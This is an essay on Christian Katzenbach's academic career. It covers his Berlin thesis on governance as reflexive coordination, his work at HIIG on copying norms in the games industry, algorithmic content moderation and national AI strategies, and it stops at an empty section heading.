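# Christian Katzenbach's career, from internet governance research in Berlin to a professorship in Bremen

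## Studies and doctorate in Berlin: a theory of how communication is governed (to 2017)

Christian Katzenbach is a German communication scholar who studies how the rules of digital communication come about. He is a professor at the University of Bremen, and his best-known work is on the rules that platforms such as YouTube set for their users and on how governments, companies and the media talk about artificial intelligence. The theory behind the platform work comes from the doctoral thesis he wrote in Berlin.

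Christian Katzenbach studied media and communication, philosophy and computer science in Berlin, Madrid and Potsdam, according to *Christian Katzenbach, Prof. Dr*, his staff page at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. The computer science is relevant to his early writing, which repeatedly complains that communication scholars had stopped looking closely at technology. He was a research associate at Freie Universität Berlin from 2008 to 2012, according to *Prof. Dr. Christian Katzenbach*, his CV at ZeMKI, his present research centre in Bremen. He took his doctorate at the same university, long after he had moved to HIIG, where he began building up a research group in 2011.

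Katzenbach's first book, *Weblogs und ihre Öffentlichkeiten* ("Weblogs and their publics"), came out in 2009. His argument in this period, set out in the chapter *Weblog-Öffentlichkeiten als vernetzte Gespräche* (2010), was that communication scholars saw only a small part of what went on in blogs because they mostly cared about public communication that matters to society as a whole. Most of what went on there, he wrote, was the sort of talk that friends and colleagues have in cafés and offices, moved into a networked medium. Bloggers picked a topic because it meant something to them personally.

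Katzenbach argued that journalists were no longer the only ones interpreting the world for media audiences, since readers now also encountered bloggers' interpretations. He also argued that conversations that would once have vanished now stayed online and contained links, so others could take them up and make them part of a larger discussion. He left it to empirical research to determine whether any of this influenced the agendas of newspapers and broadcasters. He saw that personal conversation was already moving to Facebook, Twitter and StudiVZ (a German student network), which might bring blogs closer to journalism or simply make them less important. The subject soon became dated, but he remained interested in ordinary communication well below the level of politics and in how its technical form affects it.

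### What communication policy research left out

Communication policy research studies how societies regulate their media. It has traditionally examined laws, the bodies that apply them and the politics behind both. By the time Katzenbach started his thesis, the field had begun to broaden, and many scholars were using the term "governance" for all the ways in which people make and change rules and mutual expectations. These include industry self-regulation and unwritten professional codes as well as state law.

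Katzenbach accepted that shift but thought it had missed something. His chapter *Technologies as Institutions* (Katzenbach, 2012), which shares its title with a talk he gave in Zurich in November 2009, described information and communication technology as the blind spot of media governance research. He blamed the popularity of constructivism, the view that society shapes technology and that users decide what a device becomes. Constructivists had good reasons for their view, since it had displaced the older determinist view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. But scholars who attend only to what people make of a technology lose sight of what it lets them do.

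Katzenbach held that the design of a technology is itself political, because it makes some behaviour easy and other behaviour hard or impossible. He also held that the design results from social and political conflict and that people can change it. Website blocking, one of the disputes he names, shows why he needed both claims. Politicians and network operators fight over whether to install a block and what it should cover, so the block is an object of regulation. Once it is running, it also regulates users by keeping them from reaching the site, whatever they think of the law.

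To make this case, he turned to science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how technology and society shape each other. A second chapter, *Media Governance and Technology* (Katzenbach, 2013), written for a handbook of media law, starts from "code is law", a phrase the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made famous in 1999. It means that software can constrain what people do online much as a statute does. Katzenbach placed the phrase in a longer history. Media theorists in the tradition of Marshall McLuhan had argued that media technology has strong effects, but constructivists sidelined that work from the early 1980s. Since then, he wrote, media scholars had either studied how people fit devices into their daily lives or treated technology as a black box that triggers social change and occasionally forces regulators to react.

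He proposed to solve this problem by widening the idea of regulation to cover the ordering of behaviour by public and private law, by formal and informal means, and through talk and material things. Technology then becomes a contested part of regulation, rather than something outside it that causes regulatory problems or is the target of rules. This accepts Lessig's point but qualifies it a little, because code becomes one ordering force among several, and people fight over what goes into it.

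### Governance as reflexive coordination

Freie Universität Berlin accepted the thesis on 6 September 2016, with Klaus Beck and Martin Emmer as referees, and awarded it the top grade, summa cum laude. In *Governance – Technik – Kommunikation*, Katzenbach (2016) set out to give communication studies a concept of governance of its own. The chapter on technology is by far the longest, taking up some 110 of roughly 310 pages of text.

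The theory depends on a concept of institutions as lasting patterns of rules and expectations that guide behaviour, not as organisations. *There Is Always More than Law!* (2018), an English article in which Katzenbach applies the thesis to copyright, takes its definition from the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, who call institutions "building-blocks of social order". Institutions in this sense are expectations, enforced by a community, about how certain kinds of people should behave or how certain activities should go. They determine which actions count as right or wrong, and which as possible or impossible. A statute, a daily routine or a common saying can carry such expectations.

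Most of the time people follow such patterns without having to discuss them. Katzenbach defines governance as "reflexive coordination," which begins when people can no longer coordinate their actions by routine and have to reach an understanding about the rules themselves. This definition is useful because it makes clear when governance happens, which the looser talk of "heterogeneous regulatory structures" did not.

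The organisational sociologist W. Richard Scott had argued that three things hold expectations in place: rules backed by sanctions, shared norms, and shared habits of thought. Katzenbach adopted all three and added technology as a fourth. Building on the two earlier chapters, he argued that if infrastructures, devices and algorithms stabilise patterns of behaviour as rules and norms do, a theory of institutions has no reason to leave them out. And since people negotiate over technology as they negotiate over laws, he could add it without returning to determinism.

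He derived four research perspectives from the four dimensions. An invented example, not taken from his work, helps to tell them apart. A student films her friends dancing to forty seconds of a current hit and uploads the clip to a large video platform.

The *regulative* perspective focuses on formal rules and their enforcement. Copyright law gives the owners of the song and the recording some control over how they are used, and courts decide the extent of that control in doubtful cases. The student has also accepted the platform's terms of service, which forbid her to upload material she has no right to. Although a company wrote these terms, Katzenbach puts them in the same category as statutes and court decisions.

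The *normative* perspective covers what a community considers legitimate. People who post dance clips may think it normal to use a hit song but shabby to pass off someone else's choreography as their own. If the student does pass off someone's choreography as hers, she can expect scornful comments and may lose some followers, even if no lawyer gets involved. Her community's norms may also forbid things the law allows, or allow things it forbids.

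A researcher who takes the *discursive* perspective studies how people talk about the matter. Record companies may call such clips piracy or come to see them as free advertising, while others speak of fan culture. These words partly shape what people do, since the student who thinks of herself as a fan will hardly think of asking for a licence. Katzenbach argues that institutions in general have their deepest, and perhaps most effective, influence on what people imagine they could do.

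The *technological* perspective concerns the software. When a user uploads the clip, a program compares its sound with a store of known recordings and may mute the clip before anyone has seen it. The same platform may offer a music library from which users can add songs to their videos with one tap. Although the program discourages using music in videos and the library encourages it, both reflect decisions that somebody made and could revise.

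So far this is all routine. But if the program mutes the clip, the student objects, and thousands of others have had the same experience, then users, labels, the platform and eventually legislators may start to argue about what should be allowed. This argument is reflexive coordination. It might lead to a new clause in the law, a changed setting in the program, or just a new custom among people who post dance videos. Katzenbach would consider each of these an outcome of governance.

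### Copyright without the lawyers

The thesis also uses copyright to illustrate the four perspectives. Katzenbach starts from the observation that creators seldom mention copyright when they describe their work. Copyright was a shrewd choice because law is central to the usual account of it, in which creators could not earn from their work without legal protection and so would have no incentive to make anything new.

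His evidence comes largely from other scholars' studies of trades where legal protection is weak or missing. French chefs, stand-up comedians and magicians have developed their own rules about what a colleague may copy, and they punish offenders, for example by excluding them. In fashion, where the law cannot cleanly separate inspiration from plagiarism, the industry has flourished alongside copying. Television companies pay for licences to show formats that hardly any law protects. Many of these scholars treat such trades as curiosities in which norms fill a gap in the law.

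Katzenbach disagrees that norms are only a stopgap, because they also exist where the law is strong. The legal scholar Jessica Silbey interviewed creators in sectors that mostly have strong legal protection. She found that they held firm views on what is fair, often at odds with the statute, and that copyright and patent law had very little practical importance for the creative process. David Fagundes, who studied the stage names of roller derby players, found that informal norms developed regardless of the formal measures available. Katzenbach concludes that law is always one ordering force among others, which explains the article's title, and that researchers should not decide in advance that it is the most important one.

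The evidence supports "always more than law", but it is much less useful for determining how much more. It consists mostly of case studies, each of one trade, which cannot show whether norms or technology matter more in music. Katzenbach offers the framework as a way to make such comparisons, across and within sectors. The thesis itself is theoretical and uses copyright more as an illustration than as a test.

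### Prizes, a book and a sceptical reviewer

The thesis won two prizes. The German Communication Association gave it its biennial award for the best dissertation of 2016 and 2017. The association's section for the sociology of media communication and the publisher Springer VS gave it their yearly "Medien – Kultur – Kommunikation" prize, which paid for the book. *Die Regeln digitaler Kommunikation* ("The rules of digital communication") appeared in autumn 2017, first as an e-book and two weeks later in print. In HIIG's press release *Award for excellent research on rules of digital communication* (2017), Katzenbach said he hoped to stimulate research on media policy and internet regulation, because people negotiate the rules of media communication not only through media regulation. The institute added that nobody had conceptualised governance so comprehensively from the standpoint of communication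 studies before. The institute was praising its own researcher, but one can see what the claim rests on, since the thesis devotes a section to earlier scholars who had imported the term and then builds its own version.

The communication scholar Gerhard Vowe (2018), who reviewed the book for the journal *Publizistik*, was more critical. He called the title misleading and wrote that readers who want to learn what the rules of the digital world are, where they come from and what they do will be disappointed, because the digital upheaval is the occasion for the book and not its subject. This criticism seems fair. The institute had advertised the book as an analysis of how society discusses and regulates algorithms, copyright and privacy. Going by the contents of the thesis, only copyright gets its own section as a field of regulation, and that section comes in the last main chapter, after more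 than two hundred pages of concepts. The title of the thesis, which referred to "perspectives" for research, was more accurate.

Vowe's second objection concerned a central aim of the theory, which is to free governance from its tie to collectively binding decisions. He gave the example of a wife who discovers that her husband looks for pornography online and agrees with him on rules for the future. By Katzenbach's definition, the couple have engaged in media governance, as has every family that quarrels over time spent online. Vowe asked whether it makes sense to stretch the concept of governance, and with it the concept of politics, that far. He did not quite reject the idea, and found it at least stimulating as a way of arriving at new distinctions. But he warned that any widening also blurs differences, such as that between rules that grow out of everyday life and rules that large systems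 impose.

Katzenbach chose a broad concept of governance on principle. The summary of the book's fourth chapter, *Institutionentheoretisches Verständnis von Governance* (2018), describes a perspective that covers a wide range of regulatory structures and focuses on how people reach an understanding about rules. HIIG's *Governance between norms, discourse and technology* (2017), a short English account of the thesis, points out that much of the rulemaking for the internet happens far from parliaments and regulators, for example when a dominant platform writes its community guidelines or when the public argues about hate speech. The broad concept is therefore partly practical, since a regulator who ignores these informal processes will regulate badly. It also has a theoretical basis in the copyright studies, because a definition centred on binding decisions would have assumed that the chefs'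 and comedians' rules are marginal instead of leaving that for research to establish.

These are good reasons for going beyond the state, but they don't obviously justify including the couple, who also come to an understanding about rules. A better reply was available in Streeck and Thelen's definition. If institutions are expectations that a community enforces about whole categories of people, one couple's private bargain is not yet an institution, though a changing view of what spouses owe each other would be. Katzenbach himself places his perspective at the level of groups and societies in the English article, published some months before the review. Read that way, the concept has a lower limit, though it is still very wide.

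Vowe was more generous about the book's treatment of technology. He credited it with showing that technology can be a means and a form of regulation, where others had seen it only as a trigger or an object of regulation. As a next step, he wanted to measure which of the four dimensions changes fastest, which has the most force, and which varies most between cultures, questions that the framework raises but cannot answer.

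Vowe's last complaint was that the book lacks a connection to the work of Jürgen Habermas and to the large body of empirical research on deliberation, or how citizens reason with one another in public. That connection would be natural if governance means reaching an understanding about rules through communication. Vowe noted that the term "discourse" appears in the book's subtitle and then disappears. This is a little harsh, since the thesis has an eleven-page section on governance as discourse. But Katzenbach uses the word for framings and patterns of interpretation, which order what people do whether or not anyone exchanges reasons, while Habermas was interested in whether the reasons were any good and whether everybody affected could take part. The four perspectives help a researcher describe how the muted dance clip led to a new rule, but judging whether the student ever had a fair say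 in it would require the research that Vowe found missing.

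## Research leadership at the Humboldt Institute in Berlin (2011–2021)

Katzenbach wrote the later part of his thesis while helping to build a new research institute, HIIG. Humboldt University, the Berlin University of the Arts and the Berlin Social Science Center founded it to study how the internet and society affect each other. The Hans Bredow Institute, a media research institute in Hamburg, joined them as a partner. Google (2011) announced that each of the three Berlin founders would provide a director. Google provided the initial funding of €4.5 million for three years, according to Associated Press' *Google to open research institute* (2011). The founders held an opening symposium in October 2011 and legally established the institute in March 2012.

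HIIG describes Google's money as an unrestricted gift and reports eleven years of such funding. A timeline by HIIG (2016) also lists Cisco, KPMG and a Vodafone institute as donors, again with no purpose attached. Google's funding is relevant here because the company owns YouTube, whose copyright rules Katzenbach later studied. An unrestricted gift lets the researchers choose their topics, but they may still consider their chances of future funding.

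From 2011, Katzenbach and the institute's research director, Jeanette Hofmann, built up its Internet Policy and Governance group. He had already helped Hofmann edit a book about knowledge and property. Katzenbach coordinated the group's research agenda and led a project on the circulation of cultural goods, according to his author page at *Internet Policy Review*, a journal he helped to start. Katzenbach, Hofmann and their colleague Kirsten Gollatz wrote the chapter on Germany for the 2013 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, a report by the American organisation Freedom House.

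### Finding the governance in internet governance

Hofmann had long observed and taken part in debates at ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's domain names, and at the World Summit on the Information Society. Participants constantly used the term "internet governance" without agreeing on what it meant. Hofmann, Katzenbach and Gollatz (2017) set out to clarify the term in *Between coordination and regulation*, which appeared online in 2016 and in print a year later.

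They found that two common ideas about governance contradict each other. Researchers often understood governance as deliberate steering, in which somebody makes rules to reach a goal. But they also described internet governance as distributed ordering, with many participants and nobody in charge.

Equating governance with regulation is too narrow, because much of what orders the internet cannot be traced to anyone's plan. A technical protocol, for example, may constrain people in ways its designers never considered, and habits can become norms without anyone deciding that they should. A broader definition that counts all coordination between people as governance would cover practically everything in social life, which makes it useless for analysis.

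The three authors placed governance between coordination and regulation and defined it, as Katzenbach's thesis also does, as reflexive coordination. Following a routine is only coordination, and governance begins at "critical moments" when "regular coordination itself requires coordination". Regulation is narrower, a targeted intervention by a public or private body to influence what others do.

Domain names can illustrate the distinction. For years, .com addresses went to whoever registered them first, which was routine coordination. In the 1990s, trademark owners began to object that strangers were registering their brand names. Registrants, companies, lawyers and engineers then had to argue about what should entitle someone to a name, which is governance in the paper's sense. When ICANN introduced a dispute procedure in 1999 that could take a name away from its holder, it was regulating.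 The argument over that procedure was still governance, so regulation can be both a result of governance and its subject.

The legal scholar Michael Madison reviewed the paper for Jotwell in December 2016 and called it a helpful and important step forward. Jotwell is short for "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", so its reviews tend to be favourable. Madison noticed a resemblance to the "recursive public", a concept the anthropologist Christopher Kelty had developed from free software. Kelty's programmers care about maintaining and changing the technical and legal means that allow them to exist as a group, so they too coordinate their own coordination. Madison took this as some evidence that the model applies beyond the internet. The evidence is fairly weak, since two scholars may arrive at similar concepts without either having tested theirs, but it does suggest that the definition describes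 something recognisable.

The definition has a drawback that Madison does not discuss. If governance happens only when routines fail, a default setting that millions of people accept without noticing is not governance, however much it shapes their behaviour. Researchers can still study it as coordination or regulation. But those who look for governance will tend to find it where people complain, and people rarely complain about rules they don't know affect them.

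Katzenbach, Hofmann and Gollatz had presented an earlier version of the paper, with Hofmann as first author, in Istanbul in September 2014, two years before Freie Universität accepted Katzenbach's thesis. The thesis's central definition is therefore at least partly joint work, but Katzenbach himself built the four perspectives around it.

### How game makers judge copying

The thesis relied largely on other scholars' studies of chefs, comedians and magicians, but Katzenbach collected his own evidence on the games industry with Lies van Roessel and Sarah Herweg. The institute funded their project, which ran from March 2014 to June 2016. HIIG's *Innovation and Imitation in the Games Sector* lists three methods: reading industry handbooks, analysing public disputes and interviewing professionals.

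Games suited the question because copyright gives their makers little guidance. It protects particular expressions but not ideas or systems. Copied drawings and program code are fairly easy to recognise, but the core of a game is its rules, which can be seen only when someone plays, and differently each time. The industry flourishes even though courts have not settled the matter. The owners of *Tetris* won their case against an alleged cloner, but in most cases the judges sided with the defendant.

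The first study in *Copies, Clones, and Genre Building* (Katzenbach, Herweg and van Roessel, 2016) concerns a dispute between two game studios. In 2010 the small Dutch studio Vlambeer published *Radical Fishing*, a browser game in which the player lowers a hook past the fish, catches as many as possible on the way up and then shoots them out of the air. Vlambeer planned a version for Apple's mobile devices but kept quiet about it and made other games first, because it needed the money. In August 2011 the American studio Gamenauts released *Ninja Fishing* for those devices. The game worked in the same way but had new graphics, with a ninja instead of the fisherman and a sword instead of the gun. Vlambeer had asked Gamenauts to wait, but Gamenauts refused, though it offered to name the original in the credits.

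Game developers argued about this at length on Gamasutra, a website for their profession. The researchers collected seven articles and 247 comments and extracted 193 statements about where inspiration ends and plagiarism begins, or how imitation affects the industry. Most commentators thought that *Ninja Fishing* was not original enough. A few defended it as good business because Gamenauts had spotted and filled a gap in the market. Many more regarded game design as an art that designers should not reduce to meeting demand.

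Nearly everyone accepted imitation. One commentator pointed out that without it there would be only one first-person shooter. Developers may take a single mechanic, such as a way of aiming or matching tiles, and build on it, but they should not copy a whole game. Giving an old game new pictures (a "reskin") does not make it a new one. Many commentators also expected a developer to credit the source of an idea, and several wanted the developer to contact the original studio first. This case was hard because *Radical Fishing* had little besides its one mechanic, so taking the mechanic came close to taking the game.

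Katzenbach and colleagues report that most of the commentators did not want stronger legal protection, partly because small studios could not afford the licences. At one point they write that developers did not argue for more legal measures at all. That is too strong, because a commentator they quote several times wanted copyright to cover complete game designs and cloners to pay royalties. Although they had sorted all 193 statements, they give no figures for the different positions, only "most" or "a few".

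A bigger difficulty is that the norms did little to Gamenauts, whose game quickly reached the App Store's top ten. Chefs can shut out a colleague who steals recipes, but the commentators on Gamasutra could only spread the facts and hope that customers would care, which one of them admitted "may not do much". Vlambeer did recover. It released its own version, *Ridiculous Fishing*, in March 2013, and Apple named it iPhone game of the year. But that shows players rewarding a good game, not developers enforcing a rule. The study is therefore better evidence of what developers consider fair than of their ability to enforce it.

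Website comments also come from people who felt strongly enough to write them. For the second study, *Navigating the grey area* (2018), Van Roessel and Katzenbach held semi-structured interviews with 20 people in the German games industry, among them designers, artists, programmers, producers and market researchers. The interviewees largely confirmed the earlier findings. They rejected stricter intellectual property law because they worried it would hinder innovation and the growth of genres, and they wanted core mechanics to remain common property, no matter how original.

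They disapproved of anyone who copied a main component of a game wholesale, even the rules, which copyright law does not protect. If the copier had changed anything, their judgement depended on the circumstances. For example, they were more lenient if the new game paid homage to the old one. Van Roessel and Katzenbach found none of the firm limits on copying that other scholars had described in fashion or haute cuisine, and concluded that copyright was at most a marginal guideline. They attributed the uncertainty to the history of games, which began as something nobody could own and then became commercial products.

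Games therefore illustrate the governance paper's argument better than the chefs do, because the chefs' rules are settled. Game developers agree on the extremes, but for cases in between they have to work out each time what they may expect of one another, which is a fairly pure form of reflexive coordination. Twenty interviews in one country cannot establish how far this holds elsewhere, although the mostly English-speaking commentators on Gamasutra had drawn the line in roughly the same place.

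### Internet governance as something people do

Katzenbach had argued since 2009 that his field neglected technology and that science and technology studies offered a remedy. In 2016 he applied this argument to internet governance research in a special issue, *Doing internet governance: practices, controversies, infrastructures, and institutions*, which he edited with Dmitry Epstein and Francesca Musiani. The three had organised a panel on the topic at the Association of Internet Researchers conference in Phoenix in October 2015. A workshop in Berlin, "The Internet Rules, But How?", followed a year later.

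The word "doing" is central to the approach. Research on internet governance had developed around ICANN and the United Nations summits, where delegates meet to discuss rules. STS scholars are more likely to watch people at work and ask how a technical arrangement came to be taken for granted, often by studying a controversy as it stood before it was settled. Studying the internet this way brings in engineers who write standards and companies that design their services, whether or not they see themselves as governing anything.

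The perspective of science and technology studies (STS) also fits the paper with Hofmann and Gollatz, which grounds governance in everyday activities and offers a framework for studying how people "do" it. Katzenbach, Gollatz and Hofmann had spoken at the Phoenix conference about using STS to take internet governance apart and reassemble it. STS also helps researchers examine default settings that go unnoticed. A researcher who traces an infrastructure back to the people who built it may find an old dispute, or a choice that could have been disputed but wasn't.

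### Building places for other researchers

The special issue appeared in *Internet Policy Review*, an open-access journal that Katzenbach had helped start and managed for a time. HIIG has published it since 2012 without a commercial publisher. Katzenbach also led a research project on how scholar-run journals can finance themselves. In 2019 the journal began a series of reference articles on basic concepts of the digital society, which he edited with the media scholar Thomas Christian Bächle.

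In October 2016 the Association of Internet Researchers held its annual conference in Germany for the first time. Katzenbach organised it at Humboldt University with Cornelius Puschmann and Larissa Wunderlich. That year he also became chair of the digital communication section of the German Communication Association, a post he held until 2020. He and eight colleagues contributed an article to a debate about how the discipline should respond to digitalisation. Its title adapts a well-known saying: the future of communication studies is already here, just unevenly distributed.

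From 2017 Katzenbach and Bächle led HIIG's interdisciplinary research programme on the digital society. HIIG's *The evolving digital society* explains that the programme gave so much room to theory because empirical studies cover well-defined parts of much larger changes, and nobody could be sure that the existing concepts still fitted. The programme examined concepts such as democracy and regulation, the ways people talk about technology, and networked objects such as robots. Its researchers asked, for example, why a metaphor like "platform" is not neutral. This work continued the discursive perspective of Katzenbach's thesis, while the work on robots and autonomous weapons was closer to Bächle's interests.

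From April 2018 to March 2019, Katzenbach was back at Freie Universität as interim professor of communication policy and media economics, according to ZeMKI.

The programme also addressed a wider public through the lecture series "Making sense of the digital society", which HIIG ran with the Federal Agency for Civic Education. According to HIIG's *Research Report 2018*, that year's speakers included the sociologist Marion Fourcade, on social order and quantification, and the media scholar Nick Couldry, on data colonialism. Shoshana Zuboff spoke about surveillance capitalism and democracy in November 2019. The audience watched the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller's lecture by livestream in March 2021.

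By then Katzenbach's own research had moved towards platforms. At the Association of Internet Researchers' 2017 conference in Tartu, he and Gollatz had already applied reflexive coordination to Facebook's handling of nudity, hate speech and fake news. Many others in law, political science and communication studies were working on similar questions but had no regular meeting of their own. HIIG lists Katzenbach, Robert Gorwa, João Carlos Magalhães, Clara Iglesias Keller and Amélie Heldt as organisers of the first annual conference of the Platform Governance Research Network, held online from 24 to 26 March 2021.

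## From platform rules to artificial intelligence (2017–2021)

In May 2017 Katzenbach gave a talk on algorithms as a technological fix (a proposed technical solution to a social or political problem) for hate speech and fake news. Politicians had been pressing the platforms to deal with both problems since the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump, and the companies increasingly promised that software would do it. Much of his writing over the next four years concerns this promise.

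In March 2018 HIIG and the digital rights organisation Access Now invited academics, campaigners and staff from companies including Google and Microsoft to Berlin for a day. They discussed the use of AI in content moderation, the process of deciding which user posts to keep, restrict or remove. Gollatz, Beer and Katzenbach report in *The Turn to Artificial Intelligence in Governing Communication Online* (2018) that participants saw public pressure as a key reason for the companies' interest. New laws increased that interest. For example, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms to find and delete unlawful posts quickly, and software could check far more posts than people could.

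Developers usually judge such software by how closely its decisions match those of human reviewers. This works for images of child abuse, on which nearly everyone agrees, but much less well when reviewers disagree about whether a post is political activism or a call for violence. The participants expected people to keep handling such cases. They also expected platforms to move from answering users' complaints to scanning everything, which worried many of the participants.

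### Algorithms that rank and algorithms that block

Katzenbach's thesis had described technology as a source of order, and in *Die Ordnung der Algorithmen* ("The order of algorithms", 2018) he applied that idea to this software. He distinguished two roles of algorithms in public communication. As "relevance machines" they determine what people see, which used to be mainly up to journalists. As "regulation machines" they sort content into acceptable and unacceptable, and may block what is unacceptable.

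His main example of a relevance machine is Facebook's news feed, which measures a post's relevance by how much users interact with it. He argued that this favours short and controversial posts and so helps hate speech and fake news spread. But he was cautious about the popular claim that ranking shuts people into "filter bubbles", because the systematic studies available at the time had found evidence against it.

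YouTube's Content ID is the kind of regulation machine that muted the student's dance clip. Rights holders register their recordings and choose in advance what YouTube does with a matching video: mute it, block it, give them a share of the revenue or let them track its viewing figures. Copyright law allows some uses without permission, such as quotation and parody. Content ID cannot take these exceptions into account, so it blocks more than the law requires.

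The chapter also suggests that reflexive coordination is rare on platforms. A company can easily rewrite the rules in its software as often as it likes, usually without asking anybody. In early 2018, for example, Facebook first demoted posts from news organisations and then promoted those it considered trustworthy. Katzenbach conceded that anything like negotiation happens only in exceptional cases, when a change causes enough annoyance to mobilise users or politicians. He saw some good in the scandals over hate speech and fake news, because they had made people notice an order they took for granted.

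### Matching and prediction

By then people were using "AI" for very different programs, which made it hard to identify the problems with any of them. In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach distinguished between programs that match content and programs that predict its category. Robert Gorwa was a political scientist at Oxford, and Reuben Binns was a computer scientist there. Katzenbach's 2018 chapter had already cited an experiment by Binns and colleagues on software that detects insults on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They found that the software reproduced, and even strengthened, men's dominance over what counted as acceptable speech.

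Matching finds copies of something that a person has already identified. The program turns the known file into a short string of data called a hash, does the same with each new upload and compares the two. Cryptographic hashes are little help, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Moderation systems therefore work better with perceptual hashing, which records features people would notice, such as the corners in an image or the frequencies in a piece of music. A cropped or watermarked copy still gets a similar hash. However, a malicious user could alter a banned image until it has the same hash as a harmless one, such as a company's logo, so that the system starts blocking the logo.

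The biggest test of matching came in March 2019, after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook counted at least 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours, and its software blocked about 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. The company also added hashes of about 800 versions to a database it shared with other platforms.

Prediction is for content that nobody has classified yet. People label a large number of examples as, say, hateful or not hateful, and a machine learning program finds statistical patterns that separate the two groups. It gives each new post a score. Depending on the score, the platform leaves the post alone, sends it to a reviewer or deletes it. Facebook used such scores to find posts supporting Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Reviewers decided most cases, but the company deleted a post without review if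 its score was high enough.

A matching program can identify a song correctly and still fail to detect that the video is a parody. A predictive program can also misclassify the content itself. For example, YouTube's automated systems for finding terrorist content removed thousands of videos in which Syrian activists had documented atrocities.

Gorwa and colleagues argue that even well-optimised systems could worsen three political problems. Moderation was already opaque, and automation makes it harder for outsiders to check. Nobody outside the companies knew, for example, what rate of wrongful removals they accepted in their terrorism filters. Automation also complicates fairness, since a word may be a slur when a stranger uses it and harmless among members of the group it refers to. Finally, it hides the politics of moderation, because a database of hashes makes people's decisions about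 what to block look technical. Facebook reported how much Islamic State material it had blocked, but not whether its filters also blocked support for Kurdish or Kashmiri separatists.

The article relies on company statements and press reports, so it describes how the systems work better than it describes how often they fail. Its remark that machine learning is "famously poor" at judging context is also out of date, because language models have become far better at it. However, better software does not oblige a company to publish its error rates, and it cannot settle which separatists should be considered terrorists.

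### The promise that AI will fix it

In October 2019, Katzenbach took the argument to a wider public with a short post for *Busted*, a collection of internet myths (Katzenbach, 2019). He recalled that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had used phrases such as "AI will fix this" more than a dozen times before the US Congress in 2018. Katzenbach objected that hate speech and misinformation are social problems, for which "there is not that one single right answer". He added that the phrase hides the people who build the software and label its training images, and the commercial interests of the companies that sell it. He concluded that "humans using AI might fix some things".

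This is a good reply to Zuckerberg, but it is easy to take too far. A filter that caught most hate speech and made few mistakes would be valuable even if people kept arguing about the remaining cases. Katzenbach himself noted in the 2018 chapter that people were used to spam filters, and asked whether they wanted to get used to filters for political reporting too. The argument does establish that somebody has to decide which speech to allow, and that engineers have no special authority to do so.

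In *AI will fix this*, the introduction to a series of articles in the journal *Big Data & Society*, Katzenbach (2021) argued that platforms' turn to AI depended at least as much on politics and public debate as on the technical breakthroughs that companies credited. People had begun to hold platforms responsible for what users posted, and lawmakers were introducing stricter liability. Liability gives a platform a strong incentive to scan every post automatically, even if the software isn't very good. The history of Content ID supports his argument, since YouTube began experimenting with automated copyright checks in 2006, when it expected trouble from rights holders. If he is right, the platforms' critics encouraged, through their own demands, the automation that many of them disliked.

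### Visions of the future

The "discursive" part of this argument came from another line of work. In spring 2018 Katzenbach and Astrid Mager, a scholar of science and technology in Vienna, held a workshop on imagined futures at HIIG. They went on to write about sociotechnical imaginaries, which are widely shared visions of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim had used the concept in 2009 to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They gave the state a leading role because a government can put money and laws behind its vision. Mager and Katzenbach stressed that there are usually several such visions, that people fight over them and that companies sell them.

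In October 2018 Katzenbach began to study visions of AI with Jascha Bareis, who combined political theory with media research. According to their project page at HIIG, *The discursive and political construction of AI*, they took the hype about AI seriously because "the expectations and investments it generates are real", whether or not the hype had much substance. Researchers in the field call such talk performative, meaning that it helps bring about what it describes, for instance by attracting money and rules. The two started with German media and a few national strategies, then looked for partners in Canada, Israel, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Katzenbach held a fellowship in Canada in 2020–21.

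He gave his opinion of these visions in an interview for a report that the City of Lyon had commissioned. In the English version, HIIG's *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (2019), he complained that most concrete plans were about what was possible, convenient or efficient. The French government called AI a public good, but he said that visions spelling out what this would mean were missing. He particularly wanted "scenarios that do without AI", in which a society picks out areas where it does not want machines to sort people or make decisions.

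### One story and four national visions

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) examined 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They selected papers that governments had officially published as AI strategy between 2016 and 2020 and that contained at least some policy measures, plus one from the new Biden administration. The documents include China's development plan of July 2017, a summary of a White House summit, a Pentagon strategy, a report by a French expert group and a speech by President Emmanuel Macron.

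They used an interpretive method, reading all the documents closely without regard to country, grouping the recurring themes and working out how these fitted together into a story. They focused more on how the governments argued than on budgets and regulations. They supported their interpretation with quotations and did not count how often each theme appeared.

The shared story begins with the claim that AI is inevitable. In some passages, AI is a complete break with the past. President Trump, for example, spoke of being "on the verge of new technological revolutions". In others, AI continues a proud tradition. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's advisers, listed American oil and American medicine before machine learning. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions present technology as an independent force to which people can only adapt.

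Governments also argue that AI is necessary because other countries are racing ahead. A German strategy warns that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The Pentagon predicted that without AI the United States would lose cohesion with its allies, access to markets and eventually some of its standard of living. Tying AI to prosperity and security in this way makes doing without it look irresponsible.

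The story then changes, and the future becomes uncertain, full of opportunities and dangers, and therefore in need of leaders. The Chinese government calls for stronger organisation and "a spirit of hammering nails", while Macron told his audience that they could count on him. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this fits badly with what came before, since it is hard to see what a leader could do about an unstoppable force. They think it still works politically because it creates a demand for action and presents the government as the one to take it.

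The governments' accounts then differ considerably. Germany concentrated on manufacturing, with the slogan "AI made in Germany", and promised to respect self-determination and other values linked to its constitution. In France, Macron presented AI as a humanist project for medicine and clean transport, citing Descartes and Prometheus. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry and workers, and treated progress in AI as a patriotic cause. The Chinese plan promised better living standards too, but it also described systems that detect changes in public mood early and help maintain "social stability".

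Some of these differences may come from the types of text. A president speaking at the Collège de France is likely to mention Descartes, while a planning document is likely to list applications. Bareis and Katzenbach anticipate this objection and argue that a country's choice of medium is itself part of its political culture. Their argument is plausible, but it leaves it hard to distinguish a government's aims from the effects of the occasion on which it stated them.

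### Testing the lock-in argument

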